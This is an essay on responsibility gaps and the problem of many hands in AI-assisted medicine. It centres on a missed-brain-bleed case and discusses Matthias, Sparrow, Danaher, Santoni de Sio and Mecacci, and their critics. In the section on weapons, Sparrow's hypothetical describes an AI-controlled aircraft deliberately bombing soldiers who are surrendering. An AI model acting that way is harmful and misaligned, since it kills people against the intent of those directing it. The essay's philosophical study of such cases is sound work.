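# Responsibility gaps in human-AI clinical teams and the problem of many hands

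## What responsibility means and who takes part in an AI-assisted diagnosis

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Both ideas come up when a patient is harmed after a doctor has worked with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) summarises the philosopher Andreas Matthias's argument that when machines change their own rules while running, nobody has enough control over them to be responsible for what they do. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* traces the problem of many hands to Dennis Thompson, who wrote about governments, where many officials shape a single policy.

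### A missed brain bleed

A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms that suggest a stroke. Most strokes are caused by a clot, and the clot-dissolving drug t-PA can limit the damage if given within a few hours. If the cause is bleeding, the drug makes things worse, so the emergency physician orders a CT scan first. An AI system analyses the scan and flags it as abnormal. The radiologist sees the flag, disagrees, and reports no evidence of a bleed. The emergency physician gives t-PA. The patient does have a bleed, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

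The outline comes from a vignette that Michael Bernstein and colleagues wrote for an experiment with mock jurors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes it in detail. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the patient then sues the radiologist. In a real hospital, more people would be involved in that scan. Suppose the hospital bought the software from an outside company and set the alarm's sensitivity itself.

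| Who | What they did | What they could know | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labellers | Marked old scans as showing a bleed or not, so that the software could learn from them | Those scans and their instructions | Their own labels |
| Developer (the company that builds and supplies the system) | Trained, tested and documented the software | How often it missed bleeds or raised false alarms in testing | The design, the warnings, the settings on offer |
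| Regulator | Allowed the tool onto the market | The evidence the developer submitted | The conditions of approval |
| Deployer (the hospital that chooses the system, configures it and puts it into use) | Bought the tool and set its alert threshold | Its own patients and, if it kept count, the tool's local record | The threshold, staff training, the rule for disagreements |
| Radiologist | Looked at the scan and the flag, reported no bleed | The images, the flag, and whatever the hospital had explained about the tool | The report, or a call for a second opinion |
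| Emergency physician | Ordered the scan and gave t-PA | The patient, the report, perhaps the flag | Whether and when to give the drug |

The software was right in this case, so the labellers and the developer cannot have contributed to the harm through a wrong output on this scan. If they contributed at all, they did so by affecting how useful a flag was to the person looking at it, as the hospital did when it set the threshold.

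Software of this kind typically scores each scan and flags those that score above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 scans include 50 with a bleed. With a low threshold, the tool might flag 48 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 scans without a bleed, so about one in three of its 143 flags is correct. With a higher threshold, it might flag 43 of the 50 and only 19 of the others, so about seven in ten of its 62 flags are correct, but it misses seven bleeds instead of two. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence in a hospital that uses the low threshold, and a radiologist who works there will have got used to overruling it.

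Radiologists may not know which kind of hospital they work in. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes comments from doctors who read brain scans with the help of commercial software, many of whom assumed the maker had tuned it to miss very little. A radiologist who assumes the same about a bleed detector will expect many false alarms and might dismiss a correct alert.

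The emergency physician has a different problem, because waiting also carries a risk. Bhatt, Safdar and colleagues (2013), in *Medicolegal Considerations with Intravenous Tissue Plasminogen Activator in Stroke*, found descriptions of 40 lawsuits over t-PA. In 38, the patient's side complained that doctors had failed to give the drug, and the other two concerned complications of giving it. Lawsuit counts are a poor guide to how often either mistake happens, but these suggest that an emergency physician would fear failing to give the drug more than giving it wrongly.

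In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software that analyses images directly still counts as a medical device under the agency's updated guidance, as Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute explained in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

### The senses of "responsible"

People who argue about who is responsible for the patient's injury may be using "responsible" in different senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish these senses in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

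Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. A person has it if they are a cause of the outcome, even if they are not the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring the outcome about. The bleed, the mistaken report and the dose of t-PA make up such a set. Without the report, the emergency physician would have withheld the drug, so the radiologist is a cause. The emergency physician is also a cause, because they decided to give it. The hospital is a cause only if its threshold produced so many false alarms that the radiologist stopped taking flags seriously, and establishing that would require records. Software can also be a cause, as a storm can, although here acting on its output would have made the harm less likely.

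The duties of a role are what a job requires of the person who holds it, and they exist before anything goes wrong. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) makes the designer responsible for how the AI performs and the treating physician responsible for acting on its output. The alert threshold fits this division badly, because the hospital changed how the tool performed by choosing the threshold, but neither designed the tool nor treated the patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, counts thirteen that leave responsibility with the clinician and two that point out how far influence over decisions has spread to vendors, implementers and workflow designers.

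A duty can also be a bad one. Porter and colleagues say a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A rule that radiologists must carefully weigh every flag would be clear, but it may not be achievable in a hospital where two flags in three are false and the queue of scans is long.

Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for an act or omission, and causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. An emergency physician who relied on a clean report from a competent colleague seems to be in much the same position. Whether the radiologist is blameworthy depends on how they responded to the flag. One radiologist might go back over the images, find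 a faint shadow and honestly judge it harmless, while another might dismiss the flag without a second look. Both would sign the same report and the patient would suffer the same injury, but only the careless radiologist clearly deserves blame.

Accountability is being required to explain and justify what one did, whether or not one is to blame. Giubilini borrows an old example from Bernard Williams, of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver did nothing wrong, and still owes the family an apology and an account of what happened. On the analysis by Maximilian Kiener that Giubilini follows, two things are enough to create this debt: the person helped to cause the outcome, and had an obligation to prevent it. The emergency physician meets both tests, having given the drug and having had a duty not to give it to a bleeding patient. So the patient's family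 can fairly demand an explanation from someone they have no grounds to blame. (The vocabulary is not settled. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something close to blameworthiness.)

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. In English-speaking countries, an injured patient will often sue for negligence. According to Porter and colleagues, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. In the radiologist's case, the dispute would be over breach. AJMC reports that the mock jurors in Bernstein's experiment read that radiologists must show the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. Ordinary radiologists do miss things, and *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a study of software much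 like the tool in the case, cites estimated error rates of 3–5%. A miss therefore does not prove a breach, but this one differs from an ordinary miss because a correct warning came with it.

Liability can also fall on people who did nothing wrong, such as an employer who must pay for an employee's negligence, and miss people who were at fault. Porter and colleagues warn that the clinician may become a "liability sink", a person who absorbs legal liability for failures that others caused, often because the person nearest to the harm is the easiest to sue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wants to keep accountability and liability apart partly for this reason. The purpose of a lawsuit is to find someone to pay, whereas people investigating accountability can ask everyone in the table what they did and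 why.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only for what they could influence (the control condition) and only for what they knew or should have known (the knowledge condition). *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses both conditions.

Whether ignorance excuses someone depends on whether they should have known. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses what he takes to be a light switch, but it starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him. If he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unopened, however, most philosophers would say that his ignorance was his own fault and no longer fully excused him. A hospital that never asked the developer for the false-alarm rate is like John in this second case, and so is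 a radiologist who skipped the training session on the new tool. The labellers are in a different position because no instructions would have told them about this patient.

Some philosophers hold that people are directly to blame only if they were consciously aware, at the time, that they were doing wrong. Others think it is enough that the person held the relevant belief without consciously thinking of it, or could have formed it. A radiologist who never stopped to think about the flag on a busy night may have an excuse on the first view, but probably not on the second. Negligence law follows the second view, since its standard is what a reasonable colleague would have done.

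The two conditions, knowledge and control, can be split among the parties in the table. The developer knows most about how often the tool errs but has no control over what happens to this patient. The radiologist, who controls the report, may know very little about those errors. The hospital could have given the radiologist that knowledge by passing the developer's figures on to its staff and keeping its own count of the tool's errors.

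The case as described is a problem of many hands. The radiologist meets both conditions to some degree and the hospital may as well, but an investigator might be unable to say how much either contributed to the harm. It would be a responsibility gap if the software had failed to flag the scan because of a quirk it picked up in training that no reasonable test would have exposed, and the bleed had been too faint for any competent radiologist to see. Everyone would then have done their job properly and nobody would meet both conditions, yet the injury would be just as bad and would still seem to call for someone to answer for it. Better records would help show how much each party contributed in the original case, but even perfect records would only confirm that nobody meets both conditions in the altered one.

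### Tools that advise and tools that act

The bleed detector in the case is a decision-support tool, which gives a clinician a finding but leaves the decision to them. Other systems do more. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the billing codes that American doctors use, sorts medical software by what its output does. Under its scheme, *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, "assistive" software supplies relevant data that a doctor must interpret, and "augmentative" software produces something new, such as a risk score or a classification. "Autonomous" software draws clinical conclusions by itself, at three levels. The label is a little misleading at Level I. The software there only makes a recommendation that a doctor must accept or reject, so its output still counts as advice when deciding who is responsible.

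At Levels II and III, the software acts unless someone stops it. Level II gives the doctor a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action and continues until a doctor intervenes. A Level II version of the bleed detector would block the t-PA order after a flag unless the emergency physician overrode the block. It might well have saved this patient, but it would also have delayed the drug for patients whose flags were false, and most flags are false at the low threshold. The physician's role also changes from making a decision to failing to interrupt one, so whether the physician had control depends on how much time and warning the system allowed.

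Some tools act alone. The Berlin company Vara announced on 2 September 2026 that it had received European certification for software that reports some mammograms as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026). All other examinations go to a radiologist. Vara's monitoring system tracks the operating point, detection rate and recall rate at each screening site, and can switch off automatic reporting at a site where these figures move outside set limits. If such a tool clears a mammogram that shows a cancer, no radiologist had control over the report or knowledge of the image. Any responsibility must then lie with the developer, the regulator or the deployer, or with nobody.

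The AMA's House of Delegates has adopted a policy that AI should serve as an assistive tool and not as an autonomous decision-maker, as the AMA announced after its annual meeting.

### How many doctors use AI

AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of the 1,692 American physicians surveyed in January and February named at least one way they use AI in their practice. The circulating claim that 81% use AI, against 38% in 2023, comes from an AMA press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. The 81% covers "awareness or use", so it also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so the 38% should be compared with the 72%. Even that comparison is rough, because the AMA had lengthened its list of uses and begun to count partly completed questionnaires.

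Much of this use is unlike the CT case. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, at 30%. Only 17% of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. That figure is an average across all specialties, but diagnostic software is concentrated in a few. The FDA authorised 1,430 AI devices between September 1995 and December 2025, and AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 76% were for radiology and none were for psychiatry. Radiologists are therefore probably much more likely than the average doctor to face a flag they disagree with.

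## The argument that learning systems leave no one responsible

In the altered version of the CT case, nobody seems to be responsible for the patient's injury. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines will make such cases common. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
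2. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator, by telling the operator what the machine will do. The operator is therefore responsible for what happens when the machine works as described, and the maker is responsible when it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so no manual can describe in advance what it will do.
4. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
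5. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so law and morality will have to deal with the gap. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together.

A candle illustrates how a manual divides responsibility between user and manufacturer, with common knowledge serving as the manual. Someone who burns down their own house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias's example of a learning machine is an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this particular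 wait. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. So he accepts that someone can be responsible for putting a machine into use even if nobody is responsible for what it then does.

### A cancer detector where there is no pathologist

*Lung cancer cell identification based on artificial neural network ensembles* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2002) describes the real program that Matthias uses as his medical example. The program looks for cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies using neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. Several networks examine each cell, and the program counts it as normal only if all of them classify it as normal. A second group of networks then classifies each remaining cell as normal or as one of four types of lung cancer, whichever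 gets the most votes.

The voting rule makes missed cancers rare and false alarms more common. Suppose the first group has five networks, each of which mistakes one cancer cell in ten for a normal cell and one normal cell in twenty for cancer. If their errors were independent, only one cancer cell in 100,000 would get past all five, but about 23% of normal cells would trigger a false alarm from at least one network. The actual effect would be less extreme, because real networks tend to share some errors and the second group would clear some of the false alarms.

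Matthias imagines a clinic using this software in a rural area without an experienced pathologist. A false alarm there could cause a healthy person great expense and distress. He argues that the programmer is not responsible if everyone knew the software's limits beforehand, because the programmer did everything possible to prevent the more dangerous kind of error. In his view, society as a whole decided to accept the risk.

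This is a strange example for his argument, because the designers had control over how often false alarms would occur when they chose the voting rule. Matthias thinks they chose correctly, and he may be right, but then their defence is that they made a good decision, not that they had no control. He also doesn't say that the software keeps learning in the clinic, as the lift does in the office tower.

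In another footnote, Matthias rejects the obvious solution of having a pathologist check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He says the machine exists for places that have no pathologist, and that if every machine could come with an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine.

That is wrong for most of today's diagnostic software. In the CT case, two doctors stand between the software and the patient. The hospital still has good reasons to want the software, because radiologists miss some bleeds and can't read every scan at once. Some clinics do still resemble the one Matthias imagined. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) discusses diagnostic systems in Tanzania that were designed to replace human readers, with no way to override the output and no requirement to tell patients. But the paper traces the lack of accountability to governance and design, and argues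 that more accurate software would not fix it. If so, the people who left out the override had considerable control over the systems.

Matthias also doubts human supervision even where an expert is available, because he thinks people cannot properly supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. The information problem is less serious in radiology than with a navigation computer, because a radiologist can look at the same scan as the software. But it doesn't go away if the software detects patterns that radiologists can't see.

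### Software that has stopped learning

Much of Matthias's argument depends on machines that change themselves during use, but many clinical models don't. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe diagnostic systems that train on well-established cases before doctors apply them to new ones. If the bleed detector works like this, its weights stay fixed and the same scan produces the same result. Matthias acknowledges that engineers can test an ordinary neural network once its training is over, but can't fully check a system that keeps learning, because it changes after they test it.

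Fixed models still change when the developer releases an update. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases where a new version gives a different output for the same input and its users can't tell why. Perhaps nobody recorded the change, or the explanation is in a technical document that doctors never see, or it is too long to read during acute care. A radiologist who has spent months learning which flags to trust could keep applying that experience to a version that behaves differently.

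But an update differs from the lift's learning because someone at the company decides to release it and can test it first. The FDA lets a developer specify in advance what kinds of changes it expects to make and how it will keep them safe. So the radiologist may not know about a change that the developer understands well and could tell the hospital about.

If most clinical software doesn't learn on the ward, the argument has to rely on opacity and unpredictability. Lang, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) argue that "black box" healthcare AI creates responsibility gaps. Even when a neural network's weights are fixed, nobody can tell by inspecting it why it flagged a scan. But people can test it on thousands of scans with known answers and count its mistakes. Matthias dismisses this reply. He says that knowing 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance doesn't rule out an error, so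 it doesn't help settle who is responsible.

This argument sets too high a standard for control. A surgeon who knows that one operation in a hundred causes serious bleeding can't tell which patient will bleed, but is still responsible for deciding whether the operation is worth the risk and for warning the patient. If control required a guaranteed outcome, hardly anyone in medicine would be responsible for anything. If it only requires reasonable foresight, a hospital that has tested its bleed detector has considerable control over the risk, even though it can't predict the next error.

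Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing about a risk does not by itself make anyone responsible for the result. They give the example of a traveller who knows that criminals might attack tourists, takes sensible precautions, and is attacked anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the traveller mainly risks their own safety, while the hospital risks its patients' safety. But they are right that foresight isn't enough for blame. If the hospital took a reasonable risk with due care, it doesn't deserve blame when a patient is harmed by bad luck.

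That would leave an injury for which nobody is to blame, as already happens in medicine. Matthias himself accepts that some accidents are blameless. He says that if a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

Error rates help less with mistakes that nobody has thought to test for. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, discuss a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the data only because hospitals usually sent them to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. The researchers noticed the pattern, and the model never went into use. Smith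 and colleagues think that if it had been used and a patient had died, the developer and the clinician could plausibly have shared responsibility. Their reasons are that a doctor should know that these patients need more care, and the developer should think about how a busy hospital might use the model's predictions.

Someone can still be to blame when a model behaves in a surprising way. A model's opacity creates a gap in blame only when reasonable testing would not have revealed the error and no competent clinician could have caught it. Some cases like this probably exist, but opacity on its own doesn't show that a given case is one of them. An investigator would have to find out what the developer and the hospital tested, and what else they could reasonably have tested.

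### A parallel argument about weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the military that this might happen, or if the aircraft has become so independent that they could neither predict nor control its choice. The officer who sent it did not control the choice either. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, whose commanders don't fully control them but who aren't fully responsible for their own decisions.

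Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, considers it unrealistic to give up learning systems.

Sparrow concedes that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land in the wrong place, and the officer who decided to fire is responsible for that decision. The responsibility gap Sparrow describes arises only when the machine acts on its own aims and reasons. A bleed detector has no aims, so a hospital that installs one knowing it sometimes makes mistakes is in much the same position as the artillery officer.

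Another of Sparrow's examples is closer to the CT case. A fighter pilot has seconds to decide whether to fire and relies on a display where an AI system has marked other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is responsible if the display is wrong, and leaves the question open. The radiologist is in a better position than the pilot because they can examine the scan themselves. The emergency physician, who has to act quickly on someone else's report, is more like the pilot, although in the original case the mistaken report came from a person.

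### The desire to punish someone

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) separates compensation from punishment, which Matthias had not done. Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill. An insurance fund could pay the victims, or the law could make companies pay for the harm their machines cause whether or not anyone was at fault. But compensation doesn't satisfy the many victims who also want to see a wrongdoer punished.

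Danaher argues that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and the victims will look for someone who deserves punishment. The robots can't deserve it because they lack the necessary mental capacities. Their makers often won't deserve it either, because they didn't intend the harm and weren't reckless or grossly negligent. He calls the result a retribution gap. He worries that people will punish scapegoats, or lose confidence in the law when it punishes nobody. He admits that someone who believes only in punishing the guilty could say there is no gap, because no guilty person has escaped punishment.

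The patient's family in the CT case might well want the radiologist punished. Danaher's standard would not justify punishment even for ordinary negligence, and a radiologist who examined the faint shadow carefully and misjudged it may not have been negligent. The radiologist is still an obvious scapegoat because they signed a report that contradicted a correct warning, while the people who chose the alert threshold are harder to find. But the family might also want to punish a radiologist who missed a bleed without any software. Danaher's argument concerns machines that act with a high degree of independence, and he says that mere tools don't create the gap. His argument therefore applies better to software that clears mammograms on its own than to the bleed detector.

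### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias identified only one of four responsibility gaps, the culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and nobody deserves blame. They point out that government departments and companies could produce this gap without learning machines, because so many people contribute to their actions. AI can make it worse by adding contributors and making the outcome harder to foresee. The original CT case may have no culpability gap, since the radiologist or the hospital might deserve blame, but the altered case has one.

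The moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their actions to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient because it came from an opaque system. This is less of a problem for the radiologist in the CT case, because anyone who overrules the software should have their own reasons. A radiologist who had accepted a false flag without seeing anything on the scan would find it much harder to answer the family's questions. The developer might be no help, since companies often keep the details of their systems secret.

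Public bodies have a further duty to explain their decisions to citizens, and the public accountability gap arises when AI makes this harder. The people who really made a decision are often technical staff or outside contractors, whose work the public doesn't see. Suppose the hospital is public and a technician from the developer chose the low alert threshold while installing the software. Choosing a threshold means deciding whether more patients should risk a missed bleed or a delay in getting t-PA. The public might never learn that anyone made that choice.

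The active responsibility gap concerns duties that people have before anything goes wrong. Those who design or use AI may not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A hospital manager might believe that counting the tool's errors is the developer's job. A radiologist might know that every flag deserves attention but have too many scans waiting to check each flag properly.

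This last gap differs from the others because it can make someone partly to blame. If the manager should have known that the hospital had to keep count, their ignorance is no excuse, and what looked like a culpability gap may be an ordinary failure to do their job. The gaps also need different remedies. Software that explained its flags could help a radiologist talk to the family, but it wouldn't show the public who had chosen the threshold.

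### The clinician's dilemma

Smith and colleagues make an argument about the person using the software. A developer tells clinicians that its system can notice things they can't, but also that it makes mistakes and that they should check its output. Because the system is opaque, they can't examine its reasoning as they could question a colleague about theirs. There are four possibilities:

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
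|---|---|---|
| **The clinician follows it** | The patient benefits | The patient may be harmed, and the clinician is at fault |
| **The clinician rejects it** | The patient may be harmed, and the clinician is at fault | The patient avoids the harm |

The radiologist in the CT case rejected an output that was right. According to Smith and colleagues, a clinician has no way of knowing whether an output is right. If clinicians had to take all the blame, they would be justified in refusing to use the software, and patients would lose whatever benefits it has. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes a similar "double bind" in American malpractice law.

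Smith and colleagues conclude that the developer should share responsibility with the clinician. They say a person is responsible for a consequence if they acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. Developers sell clinical software voluntarily. They can't foresee every wrong output, but they can foresee that some will occur and that clinicians will sometimes accept them. Smith and colleagues call such outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable". Matthias treats unpredictability as an excuse for the maker, whereas Smith and colleagues treat it as part of the reason the maker is responsible. Warning users doesn't transfer all of the responsibility to them, because the developer knows that clinicians won't catch every error.

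They add that clinicians may have less freedom than developers. A national health body might recommend the software, the hospital might buy it and expect staff to use it, and the clinician's insurer might expect the same.

The dilemma is convincing as a complaint about how people treat clinicians. But it doesn't show that clinicians deserve blame whenever they turn out to be wrong, since a sensible judgement can still be mistaken. Smith and colleagues also assume an opaque system, usually one that keeps changing as it learns. They concede that the argument has "less bite" if clinicians can understand the system, though they doubt complex systems will ever be understandable enough.

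Known error rates weaken the dilemma even if the software stays opaque. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. Suppose that a radiologist reading them misses one bleed in ten and correctly clears 95% of the scans without one, and that the radiologist's errors are independent of the software's. At the first hospital, with the low alert threshold, the radiologist would overrule about 95 flags, and about five of those patients (one in twenty) would have a bleed. At the second, with the high threshold, the radiologist would overrule about 22 flags, and about four of those patients (one in five) would have a bleed. When the low-threshold software doesn't flag a scan and the radiologist also finds no bleed, there is a bleed in only about one in 4,000 such scans.

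The real figures for overruled flags would probably be lower, because the bleeds that software detects tend to be easier for radiologists to see too. But a radiologist who knew figures like these would have good reason to get a second opinion before overruling a flag, especially when the next step may be t-PA. The hospital could require one every time, which would add 95 or 22 readings per 1,000 scans. The radiologist still couldn't tell whether a particular flag was right, but would know how dangerous it was to ignore one and could reduce that danger.

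A second opinion is worth much less if the second radiologist has already seen the first report and is inclined to agree with it. It also takes time, which a stroke patient may not have. The developer's figures may not hold for this hospital's patients, or may be out of date after an update.

Better information can also increase a clinician's responsibility. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), respondents judged scenarios in which a clinician approved a prescription written by an AI system with a stated confidence level. They assigned the clinician more responsibility when that level was low than when it was high. Such judgements, like the verdicts of mock jurors who hear about error rates, can be unfair, but this one seems reasonable because a clinician who knows that an output is doubtful has more reason to check it.

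The dilemma is hardest to escape when no one can check a single output directly. A second radiologist can look for a bleed, and a later scan may settle whether there was one. If software predicts that a pneumonia patient has a 15% chance of dying, another doctor can point out that it has overlooked something, such as the effect of intensive care on patients with asthma, but can't tell by examining the patient whether 15% is right. Even the patient's death wouldn't prove the prediction wrong. The hospital can test the software's accuracy only by comparing many predictions with what happened to the patients, which an individual clinician is rarely in a position to do.

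## Replies: no gap, a harmless gap, or a gap that people can fill

Even a clinician who knows the error rates and asks for a second opinion will sometimes rely on software that is wrong. If the developer and the hospital also took reasonable care, Matthias would say that nobody is responsible for what happens to the patient. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, points out that this leaves a gap only if somebody ought to be responsible. The movements of the planets leave no such gap, because nobody thinks anyone should be responsible for them.

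Some of Matthias's critics argue that people are responsible after all. Others accept that nobody is responsible but deny that this matters much. A third group accepts the gap and asks people to fill it by taking on responsibility they don't already have.

### Taking a risk without controlling the outcome

Matthias's argument needs the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, rejects that premise. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure at the wheel could cause an accident. The driver sets out anyway, has a seizure a few minutes later, and seriously injures a cyclist. The argument then runs:

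1. The driver's decision to drive was a cause of the injury.
2. The driver was able to weigh the wish to drive against the risk, and made a deliberate choice.
3. The driver knew what kind of accident might happen, though not when or where.
4. The driver is therefore responsible for the injury, despite having no control over the car when it hit the cyclist.
5. Someone who decides to use an autonomous system can meet the same three conditions, so losing control of the system doesn't remove their responsibility.

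Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar argument about military commanders. According to Oimann and Tollon (2025) in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he thinks that a commander may have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes a certain harm but does control the risk of it, and that this is enough for the commander to be responsible.

The epilepsy example is persuasive partly because the driver seems reckless. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022) suggests that a justified decision to risk a bad outcome may not be enough to make someone responsible for it, a doubt like the one about the careful traveller. If a neurologist had cleared the driver after ten years without a seizure, the driver would still have taken a known risk, but it would be hard to argue that they deserved punishment, and the handbook chapter defines a morally responsible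 person as a rightful candidate for praise or punishment. The same applies to a hospital that takes a reasonable risk with a well-tested tool.

The chapter also concedes that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. So the epilepsy argument shows that a lack of control doesn't always produce a gap, but it doesn't remove the gap in the altered CT case, where no reasonable test would have exposed the software's quirk.

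It can also be hard to tell who took the risk. The chapter treats the user as the most obvious culprit, meaning the commander who deploys the weapon or the occupant of the self-driving car. But in a hospital, the radiologist who uses the tool may have had no say in buying it.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, consider a case that is nearly the reverse of the original CT case. A radiologist suspects a tumour is malignant. An AI system that is more accurate than the radiologist, and has perhaps been right in earlier disagreements, classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist defers to the system and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Without the software, the radiologist would have stuck to the correct diagnosis.

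Ezio Di Nucci would trace responsibility to whoever delegated the task. If clinicians use software to run a lottery for scarce hospital resources, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that those clinicians had already decided how to allocate the resources and used the software only to carry out that decision. The radiologist in Lang and colleagues' own example was still trying to decide what was true, and had good reason to think the software's judgement was better.

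Another way to deny the gap is to say that the radiologist met the standard of care. If doctors accept a tool that is right 97.5% of the time, they have also accepted that it will be wrong 2.5% of the time. Lang and colleagues object that this assumes meeting the standard of care is enough to make an action morally permissible. But they don't think the radiologist did anything blameworthy either, and they ask what else anyone could have expected. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a death that nobody is to blame for leaves any responsibility unassigned.

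### Ordinary practices and professional duties

Some philosophers think Matthias is wrong to start with the conditions for responsibility, such as control and knowledge, and then check whether anyone meets them. Peter Strawson, in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, started with the ways people react to each other, such as resentment and gratitude. As Oimann and Tollon describe Strawson's view, these reactions make someone responsible, rather than following from an earlier judgment that the person is responsible.

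Daniel Tigard draws on Strawson to argue that technology creates no responsibility gap. People hold each other responsible in several ways, such as blaming someone or asking for their reasons, and they adjust these practices to very different people and situations. If blame doesn't suit a case involving AI, another response might. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer also hold that ordinary practices still work. A hospital whose software had missed a bleed could explain the failure to the patient's family and change its procedures, even if nobody blamed the radiologist.

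The difficulty for this approach is that people can hold the wrong person responsible. Oimann and Tollon give the example of a society that starts blaming very young children for what they do, which wouldn't make the children responsible. Strawson's followers usually answer that a reaction also has to be fitting. But any plausible account of when it is fitting to blame a radiologist will mention what the radiologist knew and could have done, which raises Matthias's original question again. Tigard seems right that a family can demand an explanation even when blame would be unfair. It is harder for him to show that nothing is missing when the family looks for someone to blame and there is nobody.

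Giubilini makes a related suggestion about medicine. Words like "trust" and "responsibility" come from human relationships, and he thinks that applying them to medical AI reveals more about those relationships than about the software. Talk of a responsibility gap in healthcare draws attention to obligations that professionals had before AI tools arrived. For example, emergency physicians already had a duty to look for a bleed before giving t-PA when no software could flag one, and buying the software doesn't cancel that duty.

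This helps to explain why an injury that no one answers for seems worse in a hospital than it might elsewhere, since patients rely on people who have promised to look after them. It is less helpful for the developer and the data labellers, who never had a professional relationship with the patient. The old duties also assume that a doctor can investigate the patient's condition, so they don't settle how much checking a doctor owes when a program has done part of the investigating.

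### An abundance of responsible people

Kiener concludes, contrary to Matthias, that AI makes too many people responsible. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable, or obliged to explain oneself, as the blameless lorry driver is. He calls this answerability "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault.

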